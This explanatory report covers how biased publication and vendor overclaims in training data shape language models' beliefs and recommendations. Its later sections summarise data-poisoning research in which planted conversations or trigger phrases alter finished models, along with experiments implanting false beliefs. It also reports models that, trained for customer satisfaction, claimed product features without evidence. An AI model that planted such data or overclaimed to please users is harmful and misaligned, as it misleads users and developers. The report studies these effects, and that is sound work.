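To find out what journals leave out, researchers need a list of every trial. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) had such a list because companies must submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval for a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* compared the FDA's conclusions about 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published.

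| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive, while the FDA's files showed 38 positive trials out of 74 (51 percent). The published effect sizes were also 32 percent larger on average than those in the files.

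Eleven of the trials in the table were published with a better result than the FDA thought they deserved. Reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant, without stating false data, is called spin. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, measured how common spin is in reports of 72 trials where the treatment had made no significant difference to the main outcome. They found it in the conclusions of 58 percent of the abstracts. Trial authors typically emphasised a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients that had turned out better, or treated the lack of a difference as proof that two treatments worked equally well.

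The sample wasn't limited to sponsored trials, so researchers don't need a sponsor to spin their results. Spin in abstracts is especially relevant to language models, which may be given an abstract without the full paper.

The infant formula trials contain a likely example. Of the 37 industry-funded trials that measured weight gain, 2 found a significant benefit from the added ingredients, but 14 drew a positive conclusion about weight gain. None of the seven independently funded trials did. Some of the 14 conclusions may be fair, because normal growth on a new formula could be good news to a parent. But Mugambi and colleagues judged that the positive conclusions in these trials often went beyond the data.

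#### Why a fact-checker would miss much of this

Suppose a developer builds a tool that checks each statement in the training data against the underlying records and removes every document that misdescribes its own results. A perfect version would catch the 11 antidepressant papers that presented weak results as positive. If it corrected those papers instead of removing them, 37 of the 51 published trials would be positive, or 73 percent. That is still about 21 percentage points too high, because the tool can't add the trials that were never published.

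A real tool would do worse, because many of those 11 papers could be accurate in every sentence yet leave out the unfavorable results or put them where few people would notice. To flag such a paper, the tool would need a record of the outcome the researchers had originally planned to treat as the main one.

Companies can also advertise only their best test result. Suppose a company tests its AI detector on five kinds of text and measures accuracies of 98, 90, 70, 60 and 52 percent, an average of 74. It then advertises "98 percent accurate in testing on academic essays." This is true, but if a model trained on it describes the detector to users as 98 percent accurate, it overclaims by 24 percentage points for someone who uses the detector equally on all five kinds of text.

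Some sponsored text contains plain falsehoods, which a fact-checker could help catch. Fugh-Berman describes a 2012 plea agreement in which the drug company GSK admitted hiring contractors to write articles about the antidepressant Paxil. One article claimed that a study had shown the drug to be effective for depressed adolescents, when the study had failed on its main outcomes. Akl and Khamis report that for three of ten trials of the drug gabapentin, the manufacturer's internal reports and the published papers gave different numbers of patients.

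### Education products and AI research

Similar gaps appear outside medicine. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations of education programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens studies for quality. Studies that a programme's developer ran or commissioned reported substantially larger effects than independent ones. In a 2019 draft covering more than 150 studies, the benefits were 70 percent larger, according to St. Cloud State University's *The dark side of education research*.

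According to its abstract, *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (Best Evidence Encyclopedia, 2021) found evidence that the programmes developers paid to have evaluated were not simply more effective. This counts against the obvious explanation, that developers pay for evaluations of their best programmes.

Wolf has suggested several other reasons. A company may call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away. Evaluators may leave out students who are unlikely to benefit, or measure success with a test of their own design, as Phi Delta Kappan reports. Such a test can favour a programme by covering exactly what it teaches. None of this requires dishonesty. "Developers are proud of their products. They believe in them," Wolf said in The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*.

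These findings apply almost directly to overclaiming about education software. US law encourages schools to buy products backed by research, so a developer's favourable evaluation is also sales material. The developer is likely to publish it on its website in a tone that a quality filter would accept as educational.

AI research is harder to study in this way. The companies that build the leading models also run many of the tests, and they don't have to register them in advance. The field has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so outsiders usually can't compare what a company measured with what it published.

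One partial exception is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. The paper found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

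Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score was measured correctly. If all 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. A product page that quotes this score is reporting a real measurement, but somebody who repeats the test will probably get a lower score.

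### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

The strongest evidence about AI products comes from cases in which a vendor made a specific claim and someone else then tested the product. One example is chatbots for lawyers. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make up false information, and US judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. From late 2023, legal publishers sold tools that look up relevant documents in a database and then write an answer from them. LexisNexis said that its tool, Lexis+ AI, "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a preprint by a team mostly from Stanford University. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that looking up documents "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool.

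*Hallucination-Free?*, published by Magesh, Surani and colleagues in 2025, reports a test of these tools on about 200 legal questions between March and May 2024. The researchers had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

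Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33 percent. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six and failed to give a complete answer to over 60 percent. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that answered without looking anything up.

The hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool was about 33 percentage points above "nearly zero". The LexisNexis claim is harder to judge because it covered only linked citations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case with a working link. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed, but the answer was useless. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited the same famous case in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations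 by this standard.

The percentages don't measure how often lawyers would encounter errors in ordinary work, because the team deliberately included difficult questions, such as ones about overturned cases or based on false premises. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

Vendors have since changed their wording. Damien Charlotin's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026) traces the changes through archived copies of their websites. In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". The company has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph, which repeated the claim. The old wording remains in the page's web address and in an Australian version.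 Before the change, at least one lawyer had relied on the claim and told a court so. The lawyer was fined $3,500.

Several vendors had been careful not to overclaim, though Charlotin had expected to find that nearly all of them once promised no hallucinations. Harvey, a legal AI company, published its own hallucination rate.

These quiet edits are a particular problem for training data. A person who visits the LexisNexis page today sees the corrected title, but a developer who trains on several years of crawls may collect both versions, with no note in either that the first was wrong. An academic journal would normally print a correction that readers and models could connect to the original.

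Charlotin also warns against quoting the Stanford figures as if they described current products. Legal tools have improved greatly since 2024. The study shows how far claims about the tools were from their actual performance at the time.

### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Epic Systems sells electronic record software used by many US hospitals. The software can include a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although little independent evidence about it was public.

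*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

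Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The company's figure was therefore too high by 0.13 to 0.20, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

In practice, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

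Epic need not have invented its figures, because a model can perform well at the hospitals where it was developed and badly at another. The score also depends on how testers define sepsis and decide when it began. A hospital manager who read 0.76 to 0.83 in a brochure had no way of knowing how much these factors mattered. Epic objected to the study and overhauled the model in 2022, so the study's result applies to the earlier version.

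### Coding assistants

The evidence on coding assistants is different because the vendor ran a proper randomised trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. In May and June 2022 they asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. Those with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average and the others in 161, a 56 percent reduction with a wide confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent.

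*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent trial of newer tools, run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

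Both trials can be right. Writing a small, standard program from scratch is close to an ideal job for a coding assistant, while changing a huge project that the developer already knows in detail was hard for the tools of early 2025. Like a drug company's choice of comparator, GitHub's choice of task produced a correct answer to a question that suits the seller. A chatbot that promised METR's participants a 56 percent time saving would have been wrong by 75 percentage points, even though the figure came from an honest experiment.

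The programmers gained nothing from a sale but still overestimated the tool by about 39 points. Independent blog posts and user reviews may therefore contain overclaims too, and removing marketing text from the training data wouldn't remove them.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and described the early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. A model trained on 2025 articles about the 19 percent slowdown would probably be underclaiming if it repeated that figure to somebody asking about the tools of late 2026.

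## How repeated claims in pretraining become a model's beliefs

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing what people usually write about a product, so a claim that sellers repeat often enough can become the model's default answer. A model could instead learn to trust sellers less than independent testers. Small experiments show that this is possible, but the effect is weak. In an experiment on a larger model, the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the training documents made almost no difference. The closest real case is state media. Text that governments scripted or controlled has probably made leading chatbots more favourable to those governments.

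### What the training objective rewards

In the earlier example of the AI detector, a model predicts the text best if it learns to expect 98 percent on sales pages and 53 percent in independent reports. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning how claims differ by source.

But a user's question arrives with no sales page or news report around it. The probability of each answer then depends on what kind of page the question resembles:

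p(98 | question) = Σ p(98 | kind of page) × p(kind of page | question).

"How accurate is the detector?" is a typical heading in a vendor's FAQ, but a teacher might also ask it on a forum where somebody replies with test results. If sales pages always answer 98 percent, independent pages never do, and the model estimates a 70 percent chance that the question comes from a sales page, it gives the answer "98 percent" a probability of 0.7. A model can therefore repeat the vendor's figure even when it has learned the correct one.

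True claims might have an advantage in training because they fit together and errors don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

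When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent, a modest advantage for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49 percent, and models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed at about 50. The model then favored whichever solution was more frequent in training. When wrong solutions made up 60 percent of the training examples, it preferred them in 72 percent of pairs, and when they made up 80 percent, it preferred them in 90 percent. The truth did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

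Inflated product claims are more like a consistent rule than random errors, because a company usually gives the same figure on every page, while independent testers use different texts and get different results. If four product pages give 98 percent and five independent tests give 49, 53, 57, 60 and 64 percent, 98 is the most common figure even though most of the sources are independent.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Mathematics also differs from product claims because a capable model can work out for itself whether a sum is right, but can work out a detector's accuracy only from what people have written about it.

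### How much repetition it takes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard for whether a model "believes" a claim than whether it repeats the claim when asked. They checked whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

In one experiment, researchers took Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant, and trained it further on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally applied the false claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false made only a slight difference. The training was less effective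 for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

An inflated accuracy figure for an unfamiliar product doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it should be among the easier claims to instil. Models typically adopted the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well. Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. A vendor's claim that appears in press releases, tutorials and "10 best" lists might therefore affect a model's advice on buying or using the product, as well as its answer about accuracy.

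Slocum and colleagues added all these documents together at the end of training, whereas ordinary pretraining scatters a product's pages among trillions of other tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated that a model must encounter each piece of knowledge about 1,000 times in pretraining to use its full storage capacity. When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one, the model's capacity for useful knowledge fell 20-fold, even though it had encountered each useful piece 100 times.

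A detector with only 20 pages about it is far below these numbers. The model may learn almost nothing about that detector, in which case its answer probably comes from what it has learned about AI detectors in general. The relevant marketing share would then be that of the whole category. For a well-known product with thousands of pages about it, the product's own marketing share should matter more.

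### A rough estimate of the skew

A simple formula can show how the marketing share and the source discount interact. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the research literature:

skew = b·v·w / (v·w + 1 − v).

Here v is the marketing share of the product, and b is the average inflation in its marketing text, in percentage points. The weight w is how much a marketing document influences the model compared with an independent one. At a weight of 1 the two have equal influence, and at 0 the marketing document has none.

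Suppose 100 pages describe a product. 80 marketing pages overstate its accuracy by 20 points, and 20 independent pages state it correctly. If every page counts equally, the average error is 80 × 20 / 100 = 16 points. If each marketing page counts only a quarter as much as an independent one, the 80 marketing pages count as 20, and the average error falls to 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 points.

| Marketing share (v) | Skew with no discount (w = 1) | Skew with w = 0.25 |
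|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 10 points |
| 95% | 19 points | 16.5 points |
| 100% | 20 points | 20 points |

Deleting three-quarters of the marketing pages has the same effect as giving them all a weight of 0.25. It leaves 20 marketing pages and 20 independent ones, so the average error is again 10 points. When a filter and a discount both apply, their effects multiply. WebOrganizer's figures suggest that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps marketing pages 0.41 times as often as other pages. If the model then gives the remaining marketing pages a weight of 0.25, the combined weight is about 0.10, and the average error is about 6 points when marketing makes up 80 percent of pages before filtering.

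Like filtering, a discount changes nothing when every page comes from the seller, as the last row of the table shows.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the result:

- It takes an average, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. If that answer is the most common figure in the training text, the error in the 80-page example is the full 20 points.
- It treats independent text as accurate. The programmers in METR's trial overestimated their AI tools with nothing to sell, and journalists sometimes repeat a company's figures.
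- It ignores how many pages there are, so it treats a product with 20 pages like one with 20,000.
- It keeps w fixed, although the wording of a question could make a model draw more or less on sales pages.
- It stops at the end of pretraining.

The least certain number is w. The research on state media and on source reliability gives some idea of it, but only indirectly.

### What state media has done to chatbots

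*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence chatbots through the text used to train them. Five of the six focus on China.

#### Searching the training data

The researchers first collected text they could trace to the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches approved political ideas. They then searched the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording shared with these articles.

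About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher for the subjects the state cares about most. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, where neither a reader nor a filter could easily identify who had written the text.

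Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial chatbots, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated text and checked whether the models could complete each phrase. The models came close to the original for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. They did so at least as often as with common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the state-coordinated text in training.

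#### Adding state media to a model

The next study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same period
- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

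The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same English-language training to answer questions. Then they asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the original model, which had received only the question-answering training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After training on 64,000 documents, the models were asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The one trained on random web pages answered that it was, as the original model had, but the one trained on scripted news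 answered that China was a democratic country.

The scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news. Both sets covered similar events in the same language, so the difference probably came from how the government had presented those events.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. The researchers warn that the experiment only approximates commercial training, because the model was trained on the state media last, and models tend to be influenced more by text that comes later in training.

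#### Testing commercial chatbots

If state media shapes a model mainly in the language it appears in, the model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers to hide their original language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

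When a language model judged the answers, the gap was bigger for larger models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. For Claude, the figures were 68.8 percent for Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

Finally, the researchers repeated the comparison for 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. Each country's own media therefore probably supply much of the text in its language. The researchers used 4,941 prompts about the countries and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. Models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government, relative to their English answers, in countries with less press freedom. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary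 of the research, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet's national-language answer was more favourable than its English one 75 percent of the time for the countries with the least press freedom, compared with 54 percent for those with the most.

This last result is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but they argue that state media's influence on training data best fits all six.

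#### How far the comparison with marketing goes

State media and marketing text are alike in that an interested party publishes large amounts of consistent text for free, concentrated on the subjects that matter to it, and others copy the text. Waight and colleagues expect the influence of such text on models to be strongest when an institution writes a lot about a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly its own. They say their argument also applies to other large institutions, including companies.

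A single company meets the first two conditions only for its own products. It can't meet the third in the same way, because most marketing text is in English, and so is a huge amount of other text. But if nearly every page containing a new product's name comes from the seller, the name may work a little like a language of its own.

Sellers also lack a government's power to silence critics, and their competitors have good reason to publicise bad reviews. Rival claims may therefore partly cancel out when a user asks which of two AI detectors is better, but not when a user asks whether detectors work, because every vendor says they do. Any resemblance between marketing text and state media is probably in what models learn about whole categories of product, including AI.

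The studies also recorded only which of two answers was more favourable, not by how much, and in most cases there was no true value to compare the answers with. This is different from measuring overclaiming. An 80 percent win rate could come from many small changes in tone or a few large factual errors, and it can't be converted into a signed error or a value for w.

### When a tiny share of the data is enough

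Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested product comparisons directly in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. To find out whether an attacker who controlled a tiny part of the training data could change a finished chatbot, they trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. For some models, the attacker supplied 0.1 percent of those tokens.

For this part of the study, the team wrote conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. In the product conversations, a user asked, for example, whether HP or Epson made more reliable printers, and the assistant always preferred the same brand. In the factual conversations, the assistant always gave the wrong answer. After pretraining, every model went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on ordinary conversations.

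The team then tested the models with new questions about the same pairs. Models that had seen the planted conversations favoured the planted answers more often than models that hadn't, for both products and facts. Post-training didn't remove the effect. One of the 7-billion-parameter models answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

This makes it plausible that marketing text could shift a model's comparisons too, since product pages and similar formats make up 5 to 9 percent of filtered web text. But that text is spread over a vast number of products, while the attacker's 0.1 percent covered at most 100 comparisons. It came to 100 million tokens, so each comparison got at least a million, or roughly 2,000 pages of 500 tokens. That is close to the minimum in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. Sellers of famous products easily publish that much, but most small companies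 don't.

The planted conversations were also more direct than real marketing. They had the same form as the test questions and gave the same answer every time, whereas a product page rarely names a competitor and says which is better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the product comparisons with planted text making up less than 0.1 percent of the training data. Another of their attacks, which made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, still worked at 0.001 percent.

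### Whether models learn which sources to trust

The evidence so far would matter less if pretraining taught models to discount sources that have a stake in their claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) provides the clearest evidence that training can do something like this. The study used random strings of letters as the "sources", so the model could not know beforehand how reliable they were.

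In the first of the experiment's two stages, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. They then trained a model on definitions of the aliases (for example, that "xyz" meant Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about them (such as what xyz did for a living). Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

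In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, each beginning with one of the two strings, but no questions and answers, so it had no direct evidence about which new definitions were right. When the researchers tested it, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions began with the reliable string, so it had learned to absorb more from that source than from the other.

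The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. On one of the tests, definitions that began with a new string did even better than those with the reliable string, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also note that they used only toy datasets.

This task would be harder for a real model, because web pages don't begin with a reliable label. Most pretraining leaves out information about where a page comes from, so the model usually has to infer the publisher from the text. That information is evidently useful for learning. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that putting each page's web address in front of its text let a model reach the same performance with 60 billion tokens as it otherwise did with 100 billion.

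In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a reliable source was one that helped the model predict other text, which a source can do without being truthful. If most of what people write about a product repeats the seller's figures, the product page is very useful for predicting the other pages, and training could make the model rely on it more. In the formula, w could then be greater than 1. Sellers' pages would lose weight only if the training data contained plenty of independent tests that contradicted them.

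#### Denials and corrections

In a footnote, Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a small additional test in which they replaced the two random strings with "is" and "is not", so that some of the text said a claim was false. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements, but this was not the case when they asked about details such as the country where the person had lived.

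This evidence is slight, but it suggests that correcting a claim could strengthen it in a model. An article reporting that a detector is not 98 percent accurate still puts the product's name near the number 98, and a model might learn that association better than the "not".

#### Credible and less credible documents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a much larger model discounts claims based on their source. They rewrote their documents in several ways while keeping the false claim. One version attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, another attributed it to believable fictional ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation. The model absorbed the claim about equally well from all three.

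The effect depended on how consistently and directly the documents supported the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Research cited by Krestnikov also suggests that style may matter, since models that had learned conflicting facts tended to follow the more formal and better-written text. If this applies to claims about products, a vendor's polished white paper could outweigh a customer's hurried complaint.

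None of the versions looked like an advertisement. The experiment shows that a model doesn't give much extra weight to a famous name, but a model might still discount text that openly tries to sell something. The documents all agreed with each other, so the experiment didn't test which claim a model adopts when a seller and a tester disagree.

#### Knowing a source's reputation

Models learn which sources have a good reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims in a prompt and found that they consistently preferred the sources that people would consider more credible. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) asked models that process both images and text to rate the credibility of eight news outlets. Their ratings correlated with those of a professional rating service, although some were badly off.

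Both studies tested finished models that could see who was making a claim. That is different from discounting the claim during pretraining, when the model is still learning who is credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a related distinction from earlier research, between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. A model could correctly say that product pages exaggerate and still repeat a figure it learned from one.

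The discount during pretraining is probably weak, with w closer to 1 than to 0. The only experiment to show a discount used artificial labels and found a small effect, while the test on a 70-billion-parameter model found almost none. The state media studies also suggest that a known political motive doesn't stop a model from absorbing a text's point of view, at least when much of the text has spread beyond its original source. The main reason for doubt is that the discount grew with model size in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and the best current models are far larger than any they tested.

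Discounting sellers' claims would be most useful for products that only their makers have written about. A person who knows that sellers exaggerate can discount a claim without seeing an independent test. To do the same, a model would have to learn the usual gap between advertised and measured performance from products with both sellers' claims and independent tests, then apply it to products with only sellers' claims. The two-stage experiment with aliases is a small version of this task and gives some evidence that models can learn it.

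## What later training adds or removes

Post-training can change which products a chatbot recommends and how confidently it describes them. In three open models that researchers tracked through each training stage, preference optimization shifted recommendations away from the best-known brands, although its data hardly mentioned brands. In another experiment, training models for customer satisfaction taught them to claim product features they had no evidence for. Exaggerated claims about a product may therefore come from post-training, even if marketing text had no effect.

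### Naming a brand and recommending one

Most chatbots answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but tend to answer Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for this pattern in 102 models and 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Each model had to name, choose or recommend a brand, replying with only the name. In a fourth test, Parikh asked for a recommendation, then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

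| Request | Answers that matched the brand the same model usually named | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common answer differed from the brand they most often named |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, with follow-up question | 31% | 26 |

Models named market leaders but mostly picked smaller or more specialised brands. For example, they named Chrome, Google and Walmart but picked Firefox, DuckDuckGo and Aldi. This pattern held for all 12 developers with at least three models in the test.

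The models still listed the market leaders. In 83 percent of its recommendation lists, a model included the brand it usually named, and it usually put that brand first. But it then picked that brand from only 37 percent of those lists, little more than the 30 percent expected from random choice.

These results count against a simple version of the pretraining hypothesis, in which models recommend whatever they read most about. Such models would recommend the market leaders, which probably also have the most marketing text. Marketing text could still have an influence, because much of the web's buying advice comes from affiliate reviews, which may favour Brooks. The results are also about the models' preferences and don't show whether they overclaim, because the study didn't measure which shoes are better.

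### The stage where recommendations change

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh used Tulu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, three open models with a saved copy from every training stage.

Because base models only continue text, Parikh gave them sentences to finish. Tulu's base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The model had already learned during pretraining to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with fame.

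Parikh then gave every copy the same short lists of brands and measured how probable each brand was after the words "I'd pick". The table shows how often each copy gave the picked brand a higher probability than the named one, across the 26 categories where the two differ.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
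| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on the model's preferences. Preference optimization changed them substantially, and reinforcement learning, the last stage, left them about the same. Pretraining therefore supplied the candidates, and later training strongly influenced which one the model chose.

The timing is less certain than it looks in the table, which relies on the probabilities that models assign to brand names. When Parikh had the models write out their picks, Olmo 3 7B hardly changed during preference optimization (from 34 to 36 percent) and rose to 42 percent during reinforcement learning. When Olmo 3.1 32B recommended a brand directly instead of picking from a list, the shift had already appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

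All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. A model from another developer, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, rose from 58 to 79 percent between its base and final versions, but it has no saved copies from the stages in between. The questions were short and gave no personal details, so a runner who mentions a budget or a bad knee might get different advice.

Some biases hardly change after supervised fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social stereotypes in Olmo 2 1B, a small model. The score was 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after preference optimization and 0.594 after reinforcement learning.

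### Where the new preferences come from

The models are unlikely to have learned these brands directly from the preference data, which hardly mentions them. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train Olmo 3, looking for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The better answer recommended the picked brand three times, and the worse answer once. The search could have missed less direct associations.

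The change also affected choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the base version of Olmo 3 7B gave ketchup a probability of 72 percent and pesto 5 percent. After preference optimization, the model gave ketchup 6 percent and pesto 67 percent. The models may have learned to favor less obvious answers in general. Across all 42 brand categories, preference optimization tended to raise the probability of brands that the base model had rated less likely, though the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.23).

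Parikh suspects that this preference comes from the AI models that helped decide which answers were better. For Tulu 3, that model was GPT-4o. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favoured, preference optimization moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 14. This test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that judged Tulu's data. A similar test on the two Olmo models, using the model that wrote many of their preferred answers, found no clear movement.

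If judges pass on their preferences, a model could still acquire ones that its judge learned from marketing text, even if the developer removed all such text from the model's own pretraining data.

### Developers' own assistants

When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude, its own assistant, in 92 percent of their answers, compared with 15 percent for other developers' models. Models didn't favour their developers' other products in the same way. Google's models, for example, recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did.

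The study didn't trace this preference through the stages of training. Marketing text on the public web probably doesn't explain most of the 77-point gap, because every developer can collect the same pages about Claude. A more likely cause is that developers teach an assistant its own name and maker, which could lead it to mention that name first. Such training wouldn't mention a browser, which would fit the results for Chrome.

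Claude also helped run the tests and draft the paper, as Parikh discloses.

### Why raters reward confidence

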